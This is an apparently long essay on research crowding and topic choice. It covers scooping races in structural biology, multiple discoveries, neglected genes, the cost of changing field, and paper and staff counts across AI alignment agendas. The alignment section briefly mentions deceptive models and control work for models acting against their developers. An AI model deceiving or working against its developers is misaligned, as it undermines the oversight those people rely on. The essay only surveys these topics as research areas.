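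They therefore ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project suited to a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent, against 57 per cent for one suited to a mid-ranking journal. In a second scenario, participants said they would finish in 11 months if they imagined that a rival was likely and 17 months if they imagined that one was unlikely. Those who imagined a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions. The reductions were between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating key experiments and running extra ones.

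Scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, gave similar answers about how they would respond to a rival. More than 8,000 people took part, but they were under a tenth of those contacted, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Structural biologists differed in expecting much more competition for promising projects. In fields where researchers disagree about which problems are promising, the best problems may attract fewer rivals, and work on them may suffer less from rushing.

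### The cost of doing it again

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does but too poor for designing a drug. One published standard for drug design requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer, and about 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures did not meet it.

Later teams often solve the same protein structure again. Using the best structure for each protein instead of the first recovers about 75 per cent of the quality lost to competition. But the best one arrives on average 4.1 years after the first, while rushing makes the first available only a few months sooner.

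Repeating the work also costs money, because a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. With other assumptions about the cost of each structure, the range widens to $1.5–8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

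These figures probably overstate the cost of repeated experiments. The highest figure counts every repeated structure as a result of racing, and even the lowest counts all those that improved quality enough. Some teams would have solved a protein again even without racing, for instance because they had better equipment than the first team. But the figures leave out the cost of delays to drug development and other research. Hill and Stein offer them only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

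Structural biologists once had a way to avoid these races. A team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect others to leave that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Each extra team makes such an informal agreement a little harder to maintain, which is a drawback of crowding that a newcomer may not notice.

### What the losing team loses

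Hill and Stein's companion study, *Scooped!*, measures what happens to the team that comes second. In the races they examined, 88 per cent of winning projects led to a publication, and the rate for losing projects was only 2.6 percentage points lower. Losing papers appeared in journals with impact factors 0.19 standard deviations lower and were 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, so these races are far from winner-take-all.

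The gap in citations came mostly from editors' and reviewers' decisions about which journal published each paper. Among pairs in which both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser had 16 per cent fewer citations, but only 4 per cent fewer after an adjustment for journal. The structures were of nearly equal quality, so two teams can contribute almost the same knowledge and still differ in citations and journal prestige. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalise papers for coming a close second, which should reduce the incentive to rush.

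Losing a race can also harm a career. Over the next five years, losers received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work. Those near the start of their careers were 12 per cent less likely than winners to publish any further biomedical papers. If good researchers leave because they finished a few weeks late, science loses their later discoveries, which is a larger loss than the effort spent on a duplicate structure.

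Scientists seem to overestimate the danger of being scooped. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected a 27 per cent chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The real figure was about 3 per cent. They also expected the loser of a race to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but the actual difference is 21 per cent. The invented example above used these two penalties, and rushing was worthwhile only with the larger one. Exaggerated fears may therefore cause some of the rushing, although the example ignores the damage to careers.

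The outright waste from close races looks modest. Hill and Stein found 1,668 protein structures that lost a race between 1999 and 2017. At $120,000 each, they cost about $200 million, far less than the estimates for redoing rushed work. Teams that learned of a rival's success after collecting their data but before depositing a structure often changed their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later, and they tended to add more structures and say more about what the protein does, so some of the duplicated effort led to something new.

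### Simultaneous discovery and counterfactual impact

Cases in which scientists independently make the same discovery offer a rare view of what would have happened without one of them. The sociologist Merton (1963) calls these cases multiples in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 by 1922, and Merton studied 264. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed in 1961 that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining.

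In 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of a pair of proteins that work together, one week before a team at Leiden University deposited the same structure. The Irvine team's structure became public in June and the Leiden team's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and had 52 citations after five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a specialist journal and had 39. If only the Leiden team had done the work, the structure would have become public about two months later. The Leiden team's work did not make the structure available any sooner, but it did provide independent confirmation.

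Crowding makes such short delays more likely. Suppose each team working on a problem has the same constant chance λ of solving it in any year. With n teams, the expected wait for a solution is 1/(nλ) years, so removing one team adds

1/((n − 1)λ) − 1/(nλ) = 1/(n(n − 1)λ)

If λ is 0.1, removing one of two teams adds five years to the expected time to a solution, but removing one of ten adds only about six weeks. If the problem is ten times as hard, so that λ is 0.01, removing one of ten teams adds more than a year.

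Merton's hypothesis is not evidence that delays are usually short. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown until after his death, and he had no influence on the people who made them again. A discovery that someone repeats fifty years later counts as a multiple, but the first person to publish it may have had an enormous counterfactual impact.

Merton points out that lists of multiples record the people who solved a problem but rarely those who tried and failed. Nobody knows how many researchers it took to make a discovery "inevitable", and a funder who cuts the number to avoid duplication might get no discovery at all. The lists also can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries made only once.

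Michaël Bikard took a more systematic approach in 2020, looking for similar papers that came out at about the same time and that later papers often cite together. Hill and Stein note that this misses cases where one team got nearly all the citations or the other gave up. The protein data avoid this problem for late races because they include unpublished structures. About 15 per cent of the losing projects never led to a paper.

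The protein data also show that only about 5 per cent of all projects were in close races, so few had a rival just weeks behind. However, the data can't distinguish a delay of one year from one of twenty.

### When duplication is useful

Merton argues that a redundant second discovery is not necessarily superfluous, because scientists can overlook the first and because two independent results are more convincing than one. He thinks duplication may well be wasteful on routine problems that anyone competent could solve, but much less so on fundamental ones.

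Confirmation can be very valuable when a first result is uncertain. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a study supports it 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. One supporting study raises the probability to 80 per cent, and a second independent one raises it to 94 per cent. If both studies share the same flaw, the second adds much less. The Leiden team combined crystallography with nuclear magnetic resonance and reported that the two proteins fitted together in essentially the way the Irvine team had found.

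Crowding can also make published results less reliable. If each test of a false claim has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to support it, and twenty teams test it independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be misled. When journals publish only positive results, readers see the mistaken studies but not the ones that found nothing. Duplication therefore helps only if teams can also publish negative results.

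*Large-scale assessment of the effect of popularity on the reliability of research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) compared published claims about interactions between yeast proteins with the results of large automated experiments. Individual claims about more popular proteins were less accurate, and repeated testing by many teams further distorted the evidence as a whole. Automated experiments also produce errors, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that a published claim is wrong.

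In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) also compared 51,292 claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes with the results of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper agreed with the experiments 19 per cent more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers 45 per cent more often, although the second estimate is imprecise. Among claims with more than one published finding, those from papers with overlapping authors and similar methods were less likely to replicate than those from more independent teams. These results concern how closely connected researchers are rather than how many there are, so a large field of independent teams may be more reliable than a small one in which everybody trained in the same laboratory.

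## Are important topics left unstudied, and what does it cost to move to them?

Researchers could avoid most races and duplicated work by moving to important topics that few others study. Human genes provide good evidence that such topics exist. However, papers tend to have less impact the further their authors have moved from their earlier work. This loss of impact is probably small for someone who changes topic without leaving their area of expertise.

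### How biologists choose genes

In most fields, nobody can tell whether a topic with few papers is unimportant or overlooked. Genes are an exception, because some experiments test nearly all of them at once, regardless of how much each has been studied. A genome-wide association study, for example, compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a given disease.

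Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human protein-coding genes. Just 5 per cent of these genes accounted for half of the publications, and 27 per cent had never had a full paper devoted to them. The researchers trained a model to predict how many papers a gene had, and tested it on genes left out of the training. These are the correlations between the predicted and actual rankings:

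| Information in the model | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 430 physical, chemical and biological features of the gene | 0.64 |
| The 15 most useful features only | 0.61 |
| Features and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| Features and the year of the first paper on similar genes in other species | 0.81 |
| Features and the number of papers on similar genes in other species | 0.87 |

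The 15 features include a gene's length, the amount of RNA it produces in different tissues and whether its protein repels water. They affect how easily biologists could study a gene with traditional methods. Biologists published early on the genes that were easy to find, and have kept studying them. Genes first reported by 1991 make up 16 per cent of all genes but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

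Known links between genes and diseases add little to the model's predictions of funding from the National Institutes of Health. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the real amounts, and adding 3,176 features about disease links raised this only to 0.73. Disease links alone gave a correlation of 0.43. However, some of the model's 15 original features also reflect a gene's importance. One is how rarely people carry mutations that disable the gene, which suggests how much the body needs it. The model therefore can't fully separate a gene's importance from the ease of studying it.

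Stoeger and colleagues also found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show signs of importance, but received 13 times as much attention. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the researchers sorted genes by attention. The two groups were therefore bound to differ greatly in attention, and to differ less on any imperfect sign of importance. Yes-or-no signs also count two important genes equally, even if one matters ten times as much as the other.

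Individual cases are more convincing evidence that important topics go unstudied. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, but nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018. Experiments then showed that the gene helps control the junctions between neighbouring cells. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, report that 44 per cent of the genes that a US government programme identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Difficulty no longer fully explains this neglect, since data that could guide experiments already exist for 83 per cent of the genes that have never had a full paper.

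He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, followed three decades of discoveries about yeast and found that biologists tended to study important subjects earlier. But the biologists also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. Early researchers may therefore choose important subjects that later researchers then stay with for too long.

### Where understudied genes drop out

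Richardson and colleagues wanted to know when biologists lose interest in less familiar genes. In studies that tested many genes at once, they compared the genes with statistically significant results (the "hits") to the genes named in the titles and abstracts.

| Type of experiment | Hit genes | Named by the study itself | Named by papers citing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene activity | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
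| Protein interactions | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
| Disabling genes with CRISPR | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Genome-wide association | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

The low percentages are reasonable, because an abstract has room for only a few genes. Also, 18,295 is nearly every protein-coding gene, so most of those hits can't be important discoveries. It is more revealing that the named genes were already much better studied than the other hits. Understudied genes turned up in the experiments, but researchers dropped them before they finished writing, and later papers mostly repeated that selection.

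Some of these choices are sensible. In the studies of gene activity, hits had about four times the odds of appearing in the title or abstract if chemists already knew a compound that affects them, and such a compound makes follow-up experiments easier. But researchers who avoid unfamiliar genes for fear of losing citations seem to be mistaken. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. The correlation between a gene's popularity and citations was statistically significant in 29 individual diseases, and in 27 of them papers on less-studied genes tended to be cited more.

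This comparison includes only published papers. A paper on an obscure gene may need a more striking result to get published, which would raise the average for those that are. Stoeger and colleagues warn that simply choosing a little-studied gene may not be very informative and could put a junior scientist's career at risk.

Starting from an understudied gene also doesn't guarantee a large counterfactual impact. Richardson and colleagues built a program to help biologists find such genes, and an early version pointed them to *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in ageing. It led them to discover that long genes become less active as animals age. They published this in December 2022, but a second group published the same finding in January 2023 and a third did in March, so their work probably brought the discovery forward by only about a month.

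### Could scientists choose better experiments?

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) estimated how much scientists' choices of experiments slow discovery. They represented biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, in which each experiment tests for a link between two of them. They used millions of articles published over 30 years to work out how scientists had chosen what to test, and compared this strategy with alternatives. They judged a strategy by how many experiments it needed to find a given proportion of the links known today, as the science writer Philip Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*.

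Scientists mostly studied central molecules and those close to them in the network, and this preference grew stronger over time. It probably helped their careers, but it slowed discovery, especially in mature fields. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (2018) summarises the model's finding that linking molecules far apart in the network would be more efficient, although more of those experiments would fail.

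Repeated experiments also waste effort, and the waste grows as a field matures. Suppose there are 1,000 possible pairs of molecules, 100 of them have a real link, and scientists test pairs at random. If they publish every result, nobody needs to repeat a test, and it takes about 500 experiments to find half of the links and about 890 to find 90 per cent. If they publish only the links they find, others unknowingly repeat the failed tests, and these figures rise to about 670 and 2,120.

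Rzhetsky and colleagues' measure counts all links as equally valuable, but a link to a protein involved in many cancers may be worth a hundred links between obscure molecules. If so, concentrating on central molecules is less wasteful than the measure suggests. The network also contains only links that someone has found, so it can't show what scientists have missed. The model is good evidence that scientists were inefficient in discovering what they now know, but weaker evidence that they have neglected anything important.

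In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, one of the researchers, suggested encouraging riskier choices by rewarding whole groups, as the telephone company laboratory Bell Labs did, or by funding people instead of projects. Someone with secure funding could combine a few risky experiments with safer ones.

### Do AI tools narrow the range of topics?

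AI tools let scientists search far more possibilities, but the tools need data, and neglected topics often have little. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Evans is also a co-author, and *Nature* published the study in January 2026, as FQxI's *Risky Business* notes. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots, and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

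Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These differences probably overstate how much AI helps a scientist's career. The career analysis counts a scientist as an AI user after a single AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to write one. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, about 31 per cent of scientists with 50 papers would count as users, compared with 0.75 per cent of those with one. The advantage persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

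To measure the range of topics, they converted each paper into a position in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew 1,000 papers from a field and calculated

KE = max ‖p_i − c‖

where p_i is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the sample. This "knowledge extent" is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for others. The median was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, and AI papers had the smaller extent in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

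That doesn't mean scientists study 4.63 per cent fewer topics. A single outlying paper determines each value of KE, although AI papers were also more clustered on a second measure, of how evenly papers are spread. Some of the clustering could arise just because AI papers use the same technical words. The study compares AI papers with other papers, so the range of science as a whole shrinks only if AI papers replace work that would have been more varied.

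Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds" and think they lead to overlapping work. Their evidence is that the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were more similar than the closest pairs that did. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one, so one would expect the closest match to be among the pairs without a citation anyway.

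Their result on data seems more useful for choosing a topic. Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. So AI tools may leave topics with little data further behind, but could help with neglected topics that have plenty of it, including many of the understudied genes.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more highly cited, especially when their authors adapted AI methods to their own field. Research as a whole could still cover a narrower range of topics. If a hundred chemists apply a new method to the same rich dataset, each paper may be novel compared with earlier chemistry, but all of them will be about similar subjects.

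### The pivot penalty

The largest study of what it costs to change subject is *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), in which Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers. They measure a pivot, a researcher's move away from earlier work, by comparing the journals a new paper cites with the journals the same author cited in recent papers:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the number of references to each journal in the new paper, and b is the same count for the author's recent papers. The pivot is 0 if the two have the same mix of journals and 1 if they have no journal in common. Suppose the references in an author's recent papers were split evenly between a cancer journal and a genetics journal. If the new paper's references are split evenly between the genetics journal and a computing journal, the pivot is 0.5.

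Hill, Yin and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5 per cent by citations for its field and year. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of the papers that stayed closest to the researcher's earlier work and 2.2 per cent of those that moved furthest from it. The difference was much smaller between papers by the same researcher, so most of the raw difference seems to arise because people who make large moves tend to have fewer hits whatever they work on. The smaller difference is more relevant to someone considering a move.

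The penalty has grown over the past five decades, possibly because each field now requires more specialised knowledge, which makes it harder to enter from outside. Reference lists have also grown longer, which might explain part of the increase. A paper with five references gives only a rough idea of its author's subject, so early pivots are measured less accurately, and these random errors would make the early penalty look smaller than it was.

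In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data but questioned its use of journals instead of fields. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. That seems plausible. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers pulled ahead only from the fourth year, so a short citation window could make moving to a new topic look worse than it is.

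### When events force researchers to move

Researchers often change subject because their old work is going badly, which would make moving look harmful even if it helped. The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test because it gave scientists in many fields a reason to move that was unrelated to how their own work was going. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that working on COVID-19 raised a paper's impact, but that large pivots still lowered it. Demand for a topic can therefore offset some of the penalty for moving. Scientists still chose how far to move, so those who moved furthest may have differed from the rest in other ways.

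Many of the newcomers seem to have kept to familiar material. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* examined which human genes appeared in early papers on the disease. Genes that genome-wide experiments had linked to COVID-19 received little attention unless biologists had studied them a good deal before the pandemic. A sudden rush of researchers into an important area can therefore fail to bring more attention to its neglected topics.

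Political pressure has also forced some moves. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that US scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China lost funding as relations worsened, and often changed topic. Those who changed topic had lower citation impact. Lost funding may explain part of this, since the scientists under the most pressure probably had both less money and more reason to move.

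Keeping to the same research direction can also reduce a researcher's impact when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning after 2013, when deep learning replaced many older methods. Researchers who kept to their earlier directions published more papers, but their work had less impact. Those who switched to deep learning were joining a rapidly growing topic, where papers tend to gain citations anyway. Researchers who move to a topic that stays neglected don't get this benefit.

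### Lost reputation or lack of expertise?

How we judge a mover's contribution depends largely on the reason for the penalty. If readers in the new field don't know the mover, the work may be as good as before but cited less. If the mover lacks expertise in the field, the work is probably worse.

Reputation does affect citations. In the races that Hill and Stein studied, well-known laboratories received more of the credit than obscure ones for the same discovery. A scientist who leaves the field where they are known probably loses some of that advantage. But Hill, Yin and colleagues found that papers with large pivots made less use of a field's established combinations of earlier work, which suggests that their authors didn't know the new field well. This may also explain why fewer of these papers were hits, since papers with a conventional core tend to be cited more.

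People at the start of their careers have little reputation to lose, so studying them is another way to separate the two explanations. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant wanted to change field. Applicants making the average change of field were 5.3 per cent less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who stayed in their field, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 per cent. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale has about the same effect.

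Students who changed field were also slower to finish. At any given time, those who had made an average-sized change were 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate than those who had stayed in their field. This is a sign of missing training, which a good reputation wouldn't fix. But Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in how many papers the two groups published or how often others cited them. A PhD may give students enough training to catch up, but the university had already rejected most applicants, perhaps including those who would have struggled most.

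Both explanations are probably right for established scientists, but the available studies can't show how much each contributes. Scientists seem to know that changing topics puts them at a disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that scientists avoid large pivots even when they could get substantial grants for a new topic.

### How outsiders can still renew a field

The pivot penalty seems to conflict with evidence that outsiders improve a field. After a topic's leading scientist died, outsiders wrote more highly cited papers on it. Researchers who took their results to readers in distant fields often produced surprising and successful combinations. Physicists helped found molecular biology, and psychologists changed how economists understand decisions.

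Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of an outsider. The study of scientists' deaths used subfields so small that a yeast geneticist who had never worked on spores would count as an outsider to a subfield about yeast spores. After moving into it, the geneticist might still cite almost the same journals. Hill, Yin and colleagues would then count the move as a tiny pivot, and small pivots had the highest hit rate.

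A field can also gain from outsiders even if most of them do badly. If 100 people enter from distant fields and two transform the subject, the field benefits, although the other 98 may have been better off staying where they were. Historians of science then write about the two who succeeded. Xiang and colleagues looked for a higher rate of exceptional success among students who changed field, which would make moving worth the risk, but found no reliable sign of it.

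Moving can add more to knowledge than staying if we count only discoveries that would otherwise have been missing. Suppose researchers would have 74 hits in every 1,000 papers if they stayed, and 22 if they moved as far as possible. These are the raw rates from the pivot study, which exaggerate what a given person would lose by moving. If colleagues would soon have made 80 per cent of the 74 discoveries anyway (an invented figure), staying adds only about 15. Moving adds all 22 if nobody else would have made them. The penalty for moving is therefore a much better reason for caution about one's career than about one's contribution to knowledge.

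Choosing a neglected topic doesn't always require a large pivot. A cancer biologist who switches from a famous gene to an obscure one can keep the same laboratory, methods and journals. The genetic evidence suggests that many important topics are this close to what researchers already do.

### People with no earlier field

Someone without a research record has no earlier work, network or specialised skills to leave behind, so the penalty for established scientists is a poor guide to what they would lose by starting on a neglected topic. They would mainly have to get into the field and learn the subject. Both will take little effort if the topic belongs to a discipline they have studied, since Xiang and colleagues' results concern changes of discipline.

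A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. This difference could be due to chance on the study's main measure of distance, but it was clearer on the other two measures. On a very small topic, though, only a handful of people may be able to write such a letter or supervise a PhD.

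## How crowded are the different parts of AI alignment research?

Alignment research is fairly small by most measures, but some parts are far more crowded than others. In 2025, more than 500 people worked on training current models to behave as intended, while several theoretical topics had at most ten. Counts for the whole field range from about 1,300 to well over 10,000 papers a year, and most of these counts cover AI safety, a wider field that also includes preventing misuse.

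### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 English-language papers on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and yearly output grew by 312 per cent. If the growth rate was steady, that means about 3,300 papers in 2018 and 13,600 in 2023. In ETO's newer data for 2019–24, US authors contributed to 11,829 papers, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000 papers, or about 3 per cent of all AI papers.

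In the older data, safety papers averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general. The field's fast growth could explain part of this gap, since papers in growing topics tend to get more citations.

Counts of conference papers use narrower definitions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. Only 2,182 papers qualified, but the number rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of accepted papers) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). The growth continued in 2026, when roughly 1,000 of the 12,000 papers at ICLR and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, were about safety.

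Some topics grew much more than others. Between 2020 and 2025, safety research as a whole grew almost fortyfold at the conferences in Silva's data. Interpretability fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent of the safety papers, but the number of interpretability papers still rose from 19 to about 420. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they behave, hardly grew. It went from six papers to about eight, and its share fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent.

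Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, using keywords and then a language model. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone and 609 that combined safety with AI ethics. They also counted 9,634 authors who had written only about safety, 1,233 of whom had more than one paper in the data. Most people who publish on safety therefore seem to be new to the subject or to publish on it only occasionally, although the data omit two of the largest conferences of 2025.

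### Counting people

In 2025, organisations dedicated to AI safety had about 600 full-time staff doing technical research and about 500 working on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures exclude many academics and company researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a dedicated safety group.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides technical work into about 70 research agendas and estimates the full-time staff for most of them. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and many of their estimates are wide ranges. The table combines some of their estimates for 2025 with the paper counts.

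| Topic | Papers or people | Growth | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, broadly defined | 45,000 papers, 2018–23 | 312% over the period | ETO |
| Safety at twelve conferences | 2,874 papers, 2020–25 | – | Roytburg and Miller |
| Safety at ten conferences | About 1,300 papers in 2025 | From about 35 in 2020 | Silva |
| Interpretability at the same ten | About 420 papers in 2025 | From 19 in 2020 | Silva |
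| Agent foundations at the same ten | About 8 papers in 2025 | From 6 in 2020 | Silva |
| Training current models to behave as intended | Over 500 people | – | Arb Research |
| Reverse-engineering models' internal workings | 100–200 people | – | Arb Research |
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses | Over 100 people | – | Arb Research |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 people | – | Arb Research |
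| Control: using models safely even if they are working against their developers | 5–50 people | – | Arb Research |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 people | – | Arb Research |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 people | – | Arb Research |
| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents | 3 people | – | Arb Research |

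The review gives staff estimates for eight theoretical agendas, including the last two in the table. The estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people, but some researchers appear under more than one agenda, so the real number is probably well below 73. Even 73 is less than a sixth of the number of people training current models.

### Does making models follow instructions count?

Training a model to follow instructions is alignment research if alignment means making AI do what its developers and users intend. It also makes a product more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to do it. Including the 500 people who do this work makes the technical field nearly twice as large as the staff of dedicated organisations alone, though the two groups probably overlap.

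Whether to include them depends on the problem one has in mind. Arb Research describes the case for this kind of training as relying on several optimistic assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice. Someone who mainly worries about deceptive models could accept that 500 people are improving today's training methods and still consider the problem of deception neglected.

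ETO's definition is much broader. It covers any research on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with few harmful side effects, so a paper on helping self-driving cars recognise road signs in fog would probably qualify. But it normally excludes research agendas, and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem, as much of the early theoretical work on alignment did. ETO's total therefore includes a lot of work that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field, and omits some that they would consider central.

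Definitions also affect the apparent growth rate. Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year. ETO's older figures imply 33 per cent a year for papers, while the safety papers in Silva's data doubled each year on average. Silva's categories probably explain part of that doubling. Silva put research on explaining narrow AI systems under reliability, and research on interpreting highly capable ones under safety. A researcher who explained the decisions of an image classifier in 2020 and those of a large language model in 2025 could therefore have moved from reliability to safety without changing their line of work. The conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

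### Work inside companies and on forums

Paper counts are a poor guide to effort inside companies. Arb Research lists 18 publications from 2025 on training models during or after their initial training, an agenda with more than 500 people. It lists 44 on sparse coding (breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts), which only 50 to 100 people work on. These lists are selections, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the people training current models publish little of what they learn. A topic with few papers could therefore still have teams at several companies working on it.

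Safety teams are still a small share of AI companies' staff. The same review puts them at under 5 per cent at one large company and under 3 per cent at four others.

Conference counts miss much of the work on theory because it appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers post and discuss their work. Roytburg and Miller also exclude preprints. Arb Research searched both forums and lists ten pieces of work on agent foundations from 2025, several of them forum posts, and another ten on natural abstractions. Both topics are small even with forum posts included, but they are more active than the eight conference papers suggest.

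Including forum posts makes growth harder to measure. Arb's review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, which the reviewers attribute both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. They also used language models to help process the links, and a reader found that three titles in one section were made up, although the links led to real work. The reviewers have since corrected the titles.

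### A small field or part of a huge one?

On Chu and Evans's scale, a small field publishes about 1,000 papers a year and a very large one 100,000. The 1,300 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025 would make safety a small field. Counting journals, other conferences and preprints would raise the number, perhaps to several thousand. By ETO's definition, safety had probably passed 10,000 papers a year by 2023, which would put it in the middle of the scale. The comparison is rough because Chu and Evans counted papers in Web of Science, which covers conferences poorly.

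Most individual alignment topics fall far below the bottom of this scale. Interpretability had about 420 papers at the ten conferences in 2025. *Preference alignment*, which trains models on judgements of which answers are better, had passed 200 papers a year by 2025, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). Chu and Evans's results on how field size affects the canon therefore come from fields much larger than these topics.

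Alignment papers may, however, compete for readers with the rest of machine learning. ETO's figures imply about 1.8 million AI papers between 2019 and 2024, or 300,000 a year, three times as many as in a very large field. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 papers on large language models over the same period, with the yearly number growing by 886 per cent. If that growth was steady, about 50,000 of them appeared in 2024. The ten conferences in 2025 had about 15 other papers for every safety paper.

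The evidence on collaboration doesn't settle which comparison is better. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But their network included only authors from those two fields, so it can't show how separate safety researchers are from the rest of machine learning. Many authors have only one safety paper, which suggests that many of them mainly work on something else.

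How crowded alignment research is probably depends on the topic. Someone who writes about preference alignment works in a crowded field, even if few of its members care about safety, because they use the same methods as the rest of machine learning, submit to the same conferences and need the attention of the same reviewers. Natural abstractions is a tiny field, and someone who posts about it on the Alignment Forum has a small audience that follows the subject closely.

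### AI agents as alignment researchers

A topic with few researchers may soon have plenty of research effort, because AI agents can do some of the work. Arb Research's staff estimates don't include AI agents. The review also reports that leaders of three large AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for the full automation of AI research.

The clearest examples of automated alignment research so far involve testing models. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, and the research group Transluce built agents that search leading models for a specified behaviour. Google DeepMind has a team for automated alignment research. These examples show that developers are investing in automation, but not how much human effort it replaces.

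AI agents could widen or narrow the gaps in effort between topics. Suppose 200 people work on finding weaknesses in models and five work on a theory of agency, a ratio of 40 to 1. If agents triple the first group's output and don't help the second, the ratio of effective effort rises to 120 to 1. If they instead increase the second group's output tenfold and don't help the first, it falls to 4 to 1.

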